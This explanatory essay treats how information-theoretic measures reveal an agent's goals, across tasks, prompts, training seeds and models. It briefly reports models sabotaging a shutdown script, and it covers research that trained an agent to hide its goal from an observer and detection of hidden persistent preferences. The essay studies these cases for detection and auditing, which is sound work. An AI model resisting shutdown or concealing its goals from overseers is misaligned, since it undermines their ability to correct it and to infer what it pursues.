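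A positive value shows that something about the run lasted and could have been different, but it doesn't identify that thing as a goal. Agents that strictly alternate between left and right, starting in a random direction, also score 1 bit. So would agents that all wanted the same thing but had a permanent tendency to drift to one side, which differed between agents.

Elusive information is itself useful for tracing a goal through a record. In the balanced ensemble, two moves with one move between them share 0.320 bits, of which 0.091 are elusive, meaning that the middle move doesn't reveal them. The stored goal connects the outer moves, and the visible record captures only part of that connection. With ten moves in between, the elusive part is below 0.003 bits, because ten moves are almost always enough to identify the goal.

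### The goal as a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents give a more exact test of whether the goal is a good summary of what early and late behaviour have in common. For a given probability distribution, a variable Λ is a natural latent of two stretches E and L if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: I(E;L|Λ) = 0, so that early and late behaviour share nothing further once we know Λ.
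- Redundancy: I(Λ;E|L) = 0 and I(Λ;L|E) = 0, so that anyone who has seen either stretch would learn nothing more about Λ from the other.

Mediation rules out summaries that omit something the stretches share, and redundancy rules out summaries that include details found in only one stretch. In practice both conditions hold only approximately, and these quantities measure, in bits, how far a candidate summary is from meeting them.

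In the balanced ensemble, the goal meets the mediation condition exactly, because an agent's moves are independent once we know its goal. How closely it meets the redundancy condition depends on the length of the stretches. With single moves it falls far short, since the second move adds 0.211 bits about the goal to what the first revealed. With stretches of ten moves, the second stretch adds less than 0.003 bits, so the goal is very nearly a natural latent, and it becomes a better one as the stretches get longer. A constant, such as the number seven, meets the redundancy condition perfectly, since there is nothing to learn about it, but it explains none of the 0.995 bits of information that the two stretches share.

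When goals flip and the stretches are 100 steps apart, the goal at the start of the late stretch still mediates perfectly, but early behaviour carries almost no information about it, so redundancy fails. A constant now falls short of perfect mediation by at most 0.013 bits, because the two stretches can share no more information than that.

If every agent always wants to go right and has no other memory, early and late behaviour are independent, so any constant meets both conditions for a natural latent exactly. The agent's goal meets them only because it is a constant, and the number seven would meet them too. The conditions therefore don't identify the goal as what shaped both early and late behaviour. If the agent had some other memory, such as a note of which way it went at the first step, its early and late moves might share information. Any natural latent that accounted for this information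 would describe the contents of the note, and the goal would still add no information.

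## How is goal information measured when goals are varied on purpose?

To measure a nonzero amount of goal information, an experimenter can give the same agent different goals in different runs and compare what it does. This requires choosing a distribution over goals, which specifies the goals to include and how often each should occur. Researchers have built several measures this way, for purposes that include modelling animal memory and training agents to conceal their goals. The values of all these measures depend on the distribution chosen.

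### The least an agent needs to know about its goal

Nervous tissue uses a lot of energy. In their artificial-life paper *What do You Want to do Today?*, van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010) cite estimates that the retina accounts for 10% of a resting blowfly's energy use and the brain for 20% of a human's. They therefore expect evolution to favour organisms that process no more information than they need. An animal with many possible goals has to keep track of its current one, and they asked how little information about that goal it can manage with.

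Their measure is I(G;A|S), the information that an action A carries about the goal for somebody who already knows the agent's current state S. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for every state and goal. Van Dijk and colleagues look for the policy that minimises

I(G;A|S) − β E[U],

where E[U] is the expected future reward and β sets how much performance matters compared with economy. Relevant goal information is the value of I(G;A|S) for that policy. It is the least goal information with which an agent can perform at a given level.

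One experiment used a grid of cells divided into six rooms connected by doorways. In each run, an agent had to reach a target cell, which was equally likely to be any empty cell in the rooms. The agent moved north, east, south or west, and earned a reward on arrival that was worth less the longer it took. It came close to 90% of the best possible performance with half the goal information that the optimal policy uses. This works because many targets call for the same move. If going north suits every target and going east suits only some, the agent can always go north and ignore its goal for the time being.

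The agent needed little goal information next to walls, where few moves are useful, and in remote cells, where nearly all the targets lie in one direction. It needed more in central cells, with local peaks some way in front of the doorways, where routes to different rooms separate. Van Dijk and colleagues also calculated how much of the goal information in each move was new, meaning that the agent's earlier moves hadn't already depended on it. The largest amounts were at doorways and corners. They propose defining a subgoal as a point where an agent has to start using a part of its goal that it could previously ignore. For example, a bee at first needs to know only which patch to fly to, and has to choose between the food sources there once it arrives. *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011) develops the same proposal for tasks that have different goals but share one unchanging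 environment.

In a later thesis, *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, van Dijk (2013) distinguishes two kinds of memory. The agent keeps its full goal in a persistent memory for the whole run, and at each moment loads only the part it needs into a working memory. Relevant goal information is then a lower bound on the size of the working memory. Van Dijk also found that, up to a point, an agent can use less goal information by relying more on information about its surroundings, or the reverse, without performing any worse.

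The thesis again makes every task equally likely. If there is only one target cell, I(G;A|S) is zero for every policy, including the optimal one. The optimal agent still walks to that cell, but it no longer needs to hold its goal in working memory because the route can be part of its policy, just as thermostats that are all made for 21 °C don't need a dial.

### Training agents to reveal or hide their goals

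Mutual information is symmetric, so a move gives an observer as much information about the goal as the agent used to choose it. Van Dijk and colleagues pointed out that an agent that limits its use of goal information will therefore look to an observer as if it were hiding its intentions.

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, turned this into a training method. An agent called Alice knows the goal of each episode, and an agent called Bob has to infer it by watching Alice. The researchers train Alice alone, without Bob or any model of Bob, to maximise

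expected reward + β I(A;G|S).

A positive β rewards Alice for revealing the goal, and a negative β rewards her for hiding it. To calculate the goal information, I(A;G|S), the researchers first average Alice's policies over all the goals, weighting each by its probability. They call this average the base policy and describe it as the agent's habit when it doesn't know the goal. I(A;G|S) is the average divergence of the goal-specific policies from the base policy, as in the mixture formula for goal information. With only one goal, the extra term would be zero, so training could not teach Alice to reveal or hide anything.

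In the first experiment, Alice moves on a five-by-five grid, and the goal is either the top left or the top right corner, with equal probability. When the researchers rewarded revealing the goal, Alice mostly moved sideways towards the correct corner at once. When they rewarded hiding it, Alice went straight up and turned only when a shortest route required it. They then trained Bob to race to the same goal. Bob took about 30% longer to reach it with an Alice that hid the goal than with one that revealed it. These results come from five Alices of each kind, each paired with the best of ten Bobs.

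Alice could hide her goal on the grid without traveling farther, because the two kinds of route were equally short. In the second experiment, hiding required a longer route. Each agent needed a key to open the door that was its goal, and Alice could pick up either the key for that door or a more distant master key that opened both. With no reward for hiding, Alice always took the short route, and Bob won or tied nearly every time. When Strouse and colleagues rewarded hiding, Alice learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and Bob won or tied much less than half the time.

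When Alice is trained to hide its goal and starts at the bottom of the grid's middle column, its first four moves are the same whichever corner it is heading for, so they carry 0 bits about the goal. The fifth move reveals the goal. A complete record always shows which corner Alice reached, so it carries 1 bit whether Alice was trained to hide or reveal its goal. On this grid, training changes when the information appears but not the total amount. A measurement that averages over single moves can therefore give a low value for an agent whose full record identifies its goal perfectly.

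### Goals without content

Goal information also serves as a training objective when there are no goals in the ordinary sense. In skill discovery, an agent practises without external reward. At the start of each attempt, the training program gives the agent a random code z, then rewards it for behaving in ways that let an observer infer z. This maximises I(z;τ), where τ is the agent's sequence of states and actions. After training, each code produces a recognisable behaviour that a designer can later use for real tasks.

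The designer usually fixes the distribution over codes in advance. With eight equally likely codes, for example, the information can't exceed 3 bits, however capable the agent is. Hansen, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Entropic Desired Dynamics for Intrinsic Control*, describe another problem. Because any code can come up in any state, the agent often couldn't reach a distant place in the time allowed, so it can't learn a code that stands for one. Giving it more time makes the reward too rare to learn from, and attempts to learn the distribution along with the behaviour have ended up with fewer usable codes. Hansen and colleagues instead fix how the code changes. Each new code is a small random step from the previous one, so a series of codes can lead the agent a long way. The information still comes from random variation that the designer supplies. Their agents explored more of their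 environments than agents trained with earlier methods, including in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Goal revelation

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define goal revelation as I(G;ξ), the mutual information between a person's goal G and the whole sequence of states ξ that follows. In their model, a robot assists the person without knowing the goal, which stays fixed for a limited number of steps. They want to measure how much power people keep when acting through AI systems.

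Calculating a value under their definition requires a candidate family, which is a finite list of goals the person might have, and a prior, which gives each candidate a probability, equal unless stated otherwise. The prior belongs to the observer trying to infer the goal. It may represent that observer's ignorance or how often each goal occurs in a large set of logged interactions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a different family gives different numbers, and they don't consider goals outside the chosen family.

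They then place goal revelation in a chain of four quantities, each at most as large as the next:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the most information that a person's actions could send into future states of the world, over all ways of choosing those actions. Its definition doesn't refer to goals. Directed information is the amount that the person's actual behaviour sends, counting the influence of actions on later states but not the influence of states on later actions. It can't exceed empowerment, because the actual behaviour is one of the possible ways of choosing actions.

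A goal can affect the world only through what the person does, so goal revelation can't exceed directed information. The difference between them is influence that the goal doesn't explain, such as the effects of errors and exploration.

The lower bound on goal information depends on how often people would attain their goals. Suppose each sequence of states can satisfy at most one candidate goal. An observer could then guess that the person wanted whatever happened, and would be right at least as often as people attain their goals. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this rate of correct guesses into a minimum number of bits of information about the goal. For two equally likely goals that people attain 90% of the time, the minimum is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

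We can calculate the whole chain for one move of the left/right agent, which chooses the direction it wants nine times in ten. We assume the agent always moves in the direction it chooses.

| Quantity | Half the agents want each direction | Every agent wants right |
|---|---|---|
| Floor from attainment | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |
| Directed information | 1 bit | 0.469 bits |
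| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An agent from the single-goal ensemble has as much empowerment as any other, because it could have moved either way. Its moves still transmit 0.469 bits to the world, all due to its errors. Goal revelation is zero only because the ensemble has no second goal to distinguish from the first.

Each quantity can also be large while the one before it is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person who wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do so. A robot can either open the rooms, or block them and activate a panel of seven switches that don't help with any of these goals. With the rooms open, the person has 3.70 bits of empowerment and always succeeds, and goal revelation reaches its maximum of 2 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would activate the panel instead, because that raises empowerment to 9 bits, even though the person then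 can't attain any goal and goal revelation is zero.

### Aliasing and ambiguity

Observers may fail to identify a goal for two different reasons. Two goals may lead to the same way of acting, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call aliasing. Or different ways of acting may lead to the same observed outcomes, which they call ambiguity. If Z is the way of acting that a goal produces, the uncertainty that remains after observing ξ splits exactly in two:

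H(G|ξ) = H(G|Z) + H(Z|ξ).

The first term on the right is aliasing and the second is ambiguity. The split holds because a goal determines Z and affects ξ only through Z.

In the earlier ensemble with equal numbers of left-seekers, door-seekers and window-seekers, one move reveals 0.479 of the goal's 1.585 bits. Of the rest, 0.667 bits are aliasing, because door-seekers and window-seekers act identically, and 0.439 bits are ambiguity, due to the agents' errors. Watching more moves would shrink the ambiguity towards zero but leave the aliasing unchanged. To reduce the aliasing, an experimenter would have to put the agents somewhere that reaching the door and reaching the window require different moves.

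Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measured both terms in a simulation of 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person can take eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with randomly generated probabilities. Each of the five outcomes is equally likely to be the goal, and the person always takes the action most likely to produce the current goal.

Five equally likely goals have 2.32 bits of entropy. On average, the outcome revealed 0.497 bits about the goal, about a fifth of the maximum. Most of the rest, 1.687 bits, was lost to ambiguity because the actions had such unpredictable results. The other 0.138 bits were lost to aliasing, since two goals shared the same best action in about a third of the states. The reported attainment figures correspond to a success rate of roughly 47%, so people in this simulation got what they wanted almost half the time,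 even though an observer of the outcome remained very unsure what they had wanted.

Average empowerment was 0.585 bits and the average floor was 0.274 bits, and the four quantities came in the predicted order in every state. But the best of an environment's 50 states often differed depending on which quantity was used. It was the same for goal revelation and empowerment in 57.8% of environments, and for goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. The design made such matches more likely, because every outcome was a candidate goal and there were no useless switches.

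These averages come from randomly generated environments, so 0.497 bits isn't an estimate for any real person or system. According to the paper, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, drafted the text, did the derivations and wrote the code under an author's direction, and the team used other AI models to look for mistakes. The inequalities and the split into aliasing and ambiguity have short proofs that a reader can check by hand.

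### Why the number does not show success

Suppose a person uses an interface to request one of two outcomes, each equally likely to be the goal. The interface delivers the right outcome 90% of the time. Otherwise it fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. An observer learns the goal in nine cases out of ten and learns nothing in the tenth, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. (It is higher than the left/right agent's 0.531 bits because a failure here is recognisable as a failure.)

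Now suppose somebody crosses the wires, as with the rewired left/right agent, so that each request produces the outcome meant for the other request. The person never gets the desired outcome, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits.

This follows from the mixture formula. If the goals are equally likely, exchanging their behaviours leaves the mixture unchanged and only reorders the divergences from it, so their average stays the same. If the goals aren't equally likely, the value can change, but the change doesn't track success. Suppose goals A, B and C have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and that A and B always lead to behaviour x while C always leads to y. The goal information is 0.469 bits. Exchanging the behaviours of A and C raises it to 0.722 bits because x and y then occur in more equal proportions.

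For skill discovery this doesn't matter, because a code's only meaning is the behaviour the agent attaches to it. But a person's goal has a meaning of its own, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no function of goal revelation can guarantee any level of goal attainment, although attainment does guarantee revelation.

They also derive a lower bound on goal revelation that someone could calculate from a working system's logs, even when a run can satisfy several goals at once. The calculation uses the rate at which users attain their intended goal and the average number of candidate goals that a run satisfies, intended or not. Dividing that average by the number of candidates gives the chance rate, at which a goal would be satisfied by chance. Goal revelation is at least the divergence between a coin with the actual success rate and a coin with the chance rate. If users attain 80% of their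 goals and the average run satisfies two of ten candidates, the chance rate is 20% and the bound is 1.2 bits.

A positive bound doesn't prove success, because a system that reliably thwarts its users also departs from chance. Comparing the success rate with the chance rate shows which is happening, so it makes sense to report both along with the bound in bits. The calculation also needs a label for the goal pursued in each run, which ordinary logs may not contain. If the list has only one goal, the chance rate equals the success rate, so the bound is zero even for a system that never fails.

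### Estimating goal information from a limited number of runs

The calculations so far used exact probabilities. In an experiment, researchers have to estimate the information from a limited number of runs, each with a known goal and some observed behaviour.

Because of the entropy bound, an experiment with K goals can yield at most log₂ K bits of goal information, which is 3.32 bits for ten goals. This makes results in raw bits hard to compare across experiments with different numbers of goals. A result of 2 bits means perfect identification if there were four equally likely goals, but only about a fifth of the maximum if there were a thousand.

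The simplest estimate, the plug-in estimate, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. It tends to be too high. Suppose one agent wants a door on the right, another wants a window on the right, and each moves right with probability 0.9. The true information is zero. If we observe one move from each agent, the two moves differ by chance 18% of the time. The goal then appears to determine the move completely, so the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise it is zero, so the average estimate is 0.18 bits.

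*Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) shows the same effect in 5,000 simulations of a system that carries exactly 0 bits. Small samples made the responses to two conditions look different when they weren't, so the average estimate was positive. Unrelated variables can therefore appear related (*Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples*, 2019).

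For large samples, the size of the error has a simple formula, which *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives from the errors in the separate entropies. A plug-in estimate of entropy is too low, because a sample usually looks less varied than its source. With r categories and N observations, the shortfall is about (r − 1)/(2N) in natural-logarithm units. Mutual information is H(G) + H(B) − H(G,B). If there are r goals and s kinds of behaviour, the joint entropy has rs categories and so has the largest shortfall. Subtracting it makes the total too high by

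[(rs − 1) − (r − 1) − (s − 1)] / (2N) = (r − 1)(s − 1) / (2N),

which we divide by ln 2 to convert to bits. With 10 goals, 20 categories of behaviour and 500 observations, this is 9 × 19 / (1000 × 0.693), or about 0.25 bits. An experimenter who found 0.25 bits in such a study would have no evidence that the goals affected the behaviour at all. Reducing the error to 0.01 bits would take about 12,300 observations.

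One remedy is to subtract the expected error from the estimate. Another is to collect so much data that the error hardly matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) typically applies such a correction to its plug-in estimates, and also uses samples that are very large compared with the number of categories. An experimenter can also shuffle the goal labels among the runs, which breaks any real connection between goals and behaviour, and measure how much apparent information remains.

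Goal information is harder to estimate from long records, because the number of possible behaviours grows quickly with length. Ten moves left or right can occur in 1,024 different orders. With two goals and 500 observations, the formula gives an error of 1.5 bits. Two goals can carry at most 1 bit, so the approximation is no longer valid. Sorting the records into fewer categories reduces the error. If we record only how many of the ten moves went right, there are 11 categories and the error falls to about 0.014 bits. This loses no goal information for the left/right agent, because the order of its moves is irrelevant to its goal, but merging categories may lose information for other agents.

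When every run has the same goal, r is 1 and the formula gives an error of zero. The plug-in estimate is exactly zero for a sample of any size, because the recorded goals have no entropy. The true value is also zero for the door-seekers and window-seekers, but their estimates will usually be slightly positive.

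## Which ensemble makes a goal visible: tasks, prompts, training runs or agents?

A prompt, the text that a user or company gives an AI language model, usually sets the model's task. An experimenter can change the instructed goal thousands of times a day by rewriting the prompt. But a model may also have a persistent goal that it acquired in training, such as favouring one company's products, and that stays the same whatever the prompt. Whether a measurement detects the instructed goal, the persistent one or neither depends on what varies across the ensemble.

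### Separating the task from the agent

Let T be the task or prompt, A the agent that receives it and B the agent's behaviour. The chain rule, a standard identity in information theory, splits the information that behaviour carries about the task and the agent together:

I(B;T,A) = I(B;T) + I(B;A|T).

The first term is the information that behaviour carries about the task. The second is the information it adds about which agent acted when the task is already known. If there is only one agent, A has no entropy and the second term is zero, so behaviour can carry information only about the task.

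Suppose shoppers ask an AI model to recommend a kettle or a toaster, equally often. Brands X and Y make equally good versions of both. Ordinary models recommend each brand half the time, but one model always recommends X. If we look only at that model, each answer carries 1 bit about the prompt, because it shows which product the shopper wanted, and 0 bits about the model, because there is only one model. The instructed goal is fully visible, but the preference for X appears only as a constant across prompts.

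Now suppose that half the answers come from this model and half from an ordinary one. Three quarters of the answers then recommend X, so the recommended brand has an entropy of 0.811 bits. Once we know which model answered, the entropy is 0 bits for the model that prefers X and 1 bit for the ordinary one, or 0.5 bits on average. One answer therefore carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about which model gave it. If only one answer in a hundred comes from the model that prefers X, 50.5% of answers recommend X, and the information falls to 0.0099 bits.

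The second term of the chain rule is an average over prompts. If the model favours X on only one prompt in a thousand and otherwise behaves like an ordinary model, we have to multiply these figures by 0.001.

| Share of answers from the model that prefers X | Information about which model answered | The same, if the preference appears on one prompt in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 bits | 0 bits |
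| Half | 0.311 bits | 0.000311 bits |
| One in a hundred | 0.0099 bits | 0.0000099 bits |

In the even mix, one answer to the only prompt that triggers the preference still carries 0.311 bits about which model gave it. An experimenter who knows which prompt that is can ask it repeatedly. Ten answers from the same model together carry 0.994 bits, because an ordinary model recommends X ten times in a row only once in 1,024 attempts.

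Someone who has a list of recommended brands but not the prompts learns much less about the model. Overall, the X-preferring model recommends X in 50.05% of its answers and the ordinary model in 50%, so with an even mix of the two models, each entry on the list carries about 0.00000018 bits about which model produced it. Leaving out the prompts reduces the information by a factor of about 1,700.

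The chain rule holds even if T and A are related, but its two terms are then hard to interpret. Suppose a shop sends all its kettle questions to the model that prefers brand X and all its toaster questions to an ordinary model. The prompt then identifies the model, so I(B;A|T) is zero. From the records, it would look as if shoppers get brand X because they asked about kettles. A researcher can avoid this by giving every model the same mix of prompts, which makes T and A independent.

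### Repeated samples

The smallest useful ensemble is one model's repeated answers to one prompt. The answers can differ because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Neither T nor A varies, so both terms of the chain rule are zero and all the variation in the answers is noise. But the amount of noise shows whether the model has a stable position.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, put 175 questions to each of 29 models, 20 times per question. Another AI model sorted each set of 20 answers into groups so that no single agent could sincerely hold positions from two of them. The entropy across groups is zero if all 20 answers are compatible. It averaged about 0.09 bits for 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and about 1.28 bits for a version of GPT-4.1 further trained on examples of insecure code from earlier research.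 For the question "Who are you?", ordinary GPT-4.1's 20 answers were all compatible, while the insecure-code version's answers gave five incompatible identities.

It would be a mistake to look for one persistent goal behind all the answers of a model like that. (The extra training also cost it 16 percentage points on a mathematics test, so lost ability may explain some of its contradictions.)

A model with a stable goal can still give varied answers. Graham and colleagues point to two other causes of variation, ambiguity and indifference. In one experiment, models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work, which looked like self-preservation. Other researchers found that the sabotage largely stopped when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the work. In another experiment, models varied in which country's citizens they chose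 to save. When a later team added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

A stable answer does not show that a model has a goal either. A model that always recommends X would pass a repeated-sampling test, and so would a model that always gives the correct answer to a sum.

### Different prompts

If we vary the prompt and keep the model the same, I(B;T) is positive wherever the model does what the prompt asks. Researchers who want to find a model's own values therefore look for preferences that stay the same across prompts. Several teams have reported such preferences after checking that they persist despite rewording, translation and changes in option order.

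Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that these checks changed the wrong thing. In their own tests, they kept the question the same and changed the task the model was doing when it answered. In one experiment, five models compared 15 countries in pairs on six traits, such as "better vibes" and higher life expectancy. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no context. The researchers collected 20 answers to each question in each context to separate the effect of context from noise.

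Trhlik and colleagues compared every pair of contexts for every model and trait, 300 comparisons in all, and found a statistically significant difference in 37%. Even for the factual traits, the figure was 31%. Earlier work had reported that models favour the richer countries of the Global North, but this preference depended on the context. Compared with its own average, each of the five models shifted towards the Global South when writing a video script and towards the Global North when given no context. Most earlier tests gave no context, so they measured each model near the Global North end of its range.

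A second experiment covered 50 outcomes, some of which concerned human lives. The broad ordering of different kinds of outcome stayed the same when the context changed, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. The broad ordering is a better candidate for a persistent goal than these exchange rates, but because it doesn't vary with context, it contributes nothing to the mutual information between context and choice.

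*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) likewise reports that describing a situation in the prompt shifts a model's expressed values systematically rather than just adding noise. Graham and colleagues found less movement when they asked each of 20 questions, nearly all factual, in three ways, for example neutrally, with the promise of a tip and with a threat. They split the entropy of the pooled answers into the information about the framing, which is the first term of the chain rule, and the noise within each framing, which the prompt leaves unexplained. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic had a total entropy below 0.12 bits, and in models whose answers varied appreciably, noise was several times larger than the effect of framing. The two results are compatible because a tip has no bearing on whether goldfish have three-second memories, while writing for Reddit may change which country a model calls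 cooler.

Varying the prompt alone can't show whether a constant answer reflects a goal. If a model recommends brand X for kettles, toasters and lamps, it might have a persistent preference for X, or X might make the best of all three. To tell which, we need to know what other models recommend.

Refusals can also be mistaken for constant answers. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the spread of a model's answers to a survey question across ten repeated samples and across 30 wordings, and the spread of average answers across models. If a model refuses so often that fewer than two samples are usable, the study records its spread across samples as undefined. Recording zero would have made a model that refuses indistinguishable from one that gives the same answer every time.

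### Different environments

An agent's surroundings can vary while its goal stays the same. In the single house with a fixed set point, for example, the times when the boiler fires carry information about the weather.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out exactly how much an ideal agent's behaviour reveals about its world. The world has n states, and the agent chooses one of m actions in each. An environment specifies the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. The goal is a reward function that gives every state a value, and it is the same in every environment. The agent follows the policy that collects the most reward. A policy here assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies.

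Harwood and colleagues treat all environments as equally likely. They first prove that ties almost never happen, so nearly every environment has exactly one best policy. Then they show that every policy is best in an equal share of environments. If policy P is best in one environment, we can make another where a different policy, Q, is best by swapping the effects of their two actions in every state where they choose differently. Q then has exactly the effects that P had before. This swap pairs the environments where P is best with those where Q is best, without changing their total volume.

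All mⁿ policies are therefore equally likely, and the environment determines which one the agent follows. The mutual information between the environment and the policy is the entropy of the policy:

I(environment; policy) = log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

With three states and two actions there are eight policies, so learning the best one gives 3 bits about the world. The amount is the same for any reward function that does not value all states equally. It is also the same whether the agent adds up its reward over a limited time, discounts later rewards or maximises the long-run average, with one exception when the agent plans only one step ahead.

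None of these bits concern the goal, which never varies. The result implies that the policy by itself would carry no information about the goal even if the goal varied independently of the environment. Every reward function leads to the same uniform distribution over policies, so the divergence of each goal's behaviour from the mixture is zero.

The lamp that lit up at random was a simple case of this, since an agent's moves revealed its goal only when combined with the lamp's position. In another case, half the agents want to be in the left room of a building and half in the right. They move by pressing red or green buttons, which are wired differently from building to building. An agent's policy carries 0 bits about its goal for an observer who doesn't know the wiring, and the full 1 bit for one who does.

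Varying the environment can therefore help reveal a goal, but only to observers who know how each environment works.

The exact figure of n log₂ m depends on strong assumptions. The agent must be optimal, see the full state, have no memory and never act at random. The environments can have different probabilities, but relabelling the actions in an environment must not change its probability. This last assumption is unrealistic for most software, where a command called "delete" is much more likely than one called "save" to destroy a file.

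### Different training runs

Developers usually start training from random settings and show the model its training data in a random order. A number called a seed controls these choices. Training with the same data and method but different seeds produces a family of sibling models, and A can represent which sibling answered. (The "seeds" in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* control the random choice of answers by a single trained model, which is a different ensemble.)

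If one sibling in ten develops the preference for X and the others stay ordinary, 55% of all recommendations are for X, and one answer carries 0.093 bits about which kind of sibling gave it. But if X appears favourably throughout the training data, every sibling may learn to prefer it. If they all do, each recommends X every time, so their answers carry 0 bits about which sibling responded. In Ball and colleagues' terms, the preference is then weakly emergent, because anyone who had watched a few siblings could have predicted it in the next.

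Comparing seeds therefore reveals goals that a model acquired by chance, but not goals that the training method produces reliably. Developers often most want to know about the reliable ones, because the next model trained the same way will have them too. Detecting those goals requires varying the data or the method, or comparing models from different developers.

### Different models

The information in the brand example was about which model answered. It was also about a goal only because the models differed in nothing but their goals. Real models differ in many other ways.

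Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, gave 14 models the same research and shopping tasks on live websites and recorded their clicks, scrolls, key presses and timing. A classifier trained on these records could usually tell which model was browsing. Its F1 score was 96% for the most recognisable model and 45% for the least, on different tasks, whereas random guessing would score about 7%. F1 combines the share of a model's sessions that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model.

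The instructions were identical for every model, so these differences do not come from instructed goals. They don't seem to come from persistent goals either. The classifier's most useful clues were the time before the first action and the spacing of later ones, which may depend on a model's size and the computers that run it. When the researchers delayed the actions and retrained the classifier, it relied more on things like where the model clicked. A classifier trained with one harness, the software that connects a model to the browser, did little better than chance with a second one, although training on both restored most of its performance. If the classifier were detecting persistent goals, its performance should have dropped less when the harness changed.

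Text also identifies the model that wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), classifiers recognised which model had written a passage at least 87.3% of the time in each of three groups of models, and 59.8% of the time when all the candidates came from the same family. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), models wrote without being given a topic, and a single output identified the model's family in 80.4% of cases and the individual model in 49.6%.

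If each agent has one goal G, we can apply the chain rule again:

I(B;A|T) = I(B;G|T) + I(B;A|T,G).

The first term on the right is goal information. The second is information about how agents with the same goal differ, such as in style, speed and ability. A classifier that recognises models measures the sum, so its success doesn't show that the first term is large.

Even the first term can mislead when the ensemble contains only a few models. Suppose the model that prefers X writes long answers and the ordinary model writes short ones. In the even mix, the length of an answer carries 1 bit about which model wrote it, and therefore 1 bit about the goal, because the two models have different goals. The recommendation carries only 0.311 bits, less than a third as much. Yet length indicates the goal only because the two happen to coincide in this pair of models, so removing the preference for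 X might not shorten the answers.

One way to separate length from goal is to include many models with each goal, so that the two vary independently. Another is to train copies of one model to have different goals, as researchers do when they plant objectives to test audit methods.

A preference that depends on the task can also cause confusion. *Machine individuality* (2026) studies how language models rate words and divides the variation in ratings into four parts. Differences between words that the models agree on account for 32.1% of the variation. The rest comes from each model's general tendency to rate high or low, its reactions to particular words, and noise. A preference for X across every product would show up as a general tendency, while a preference for X only among kettles would show up mainly as a particular reaction. The study found that models differ in their reactions to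 particular words, and that how a model deviates from the others on one rating scale helps predict how it deviates on another. Such a pattern is a fingerprint of the model, but a model can have one without having a goal.

### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

One line of research uses repeated samples to ask whether AI failures look like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

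error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means all its error comes from inconsistency.

For coding tasks, the calculation uses p, the share of attempts that pass a test. The bias term is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), and together they equal the failure rate, 1 − p. Suppose brand Y brings out a better kettle, so the correct answer is now Y. The model that always recommends X has p = 0, so its error is 1 and all of it is bias. An ordinary model that still chooses at random has p = 0.5, an error of 0.5 and an error-incoherence of 50%.

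A stable wrong goal contributes to bias rather than variance, because variance measures only what changes between attempts. For the same reason, a fixed goal has zero mutual information with behaviour. Bias can still reflect the goal because it compares the model's average behaviour with a correct answer from outside the ensemble.

This works only when the goal and the correct answer conflict. If X makes the better kettle, the model that always recommends X has no error. Bias also includes every other consistent mistake, such as a false belief about the capital of Australia, so a large bias doesn't show that a model has a wrong goal.

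The result also depends on what varies. Statisticians traditionally estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead took one trained model and varied its random choice of words and, on the multiple-choice tests, the worked examples in the prompt. Suppose Y is correct, but half of all training runs produce a model that always recommends X and the other half produce one that always recommends Y. If we sample repeatedly from one of the X models, all of its error is bias. If we compare training runs, the average success rate is 50% and half of the error is variance, even though no single model changes its answer.

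Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, software problems and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 samples per question. On all the tasks, errors were more inconsistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions need more reasoning, they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more inconsistent, although both groups were about equally accurate.

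In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size, though the researchers call that trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance and left the bias unchanged.

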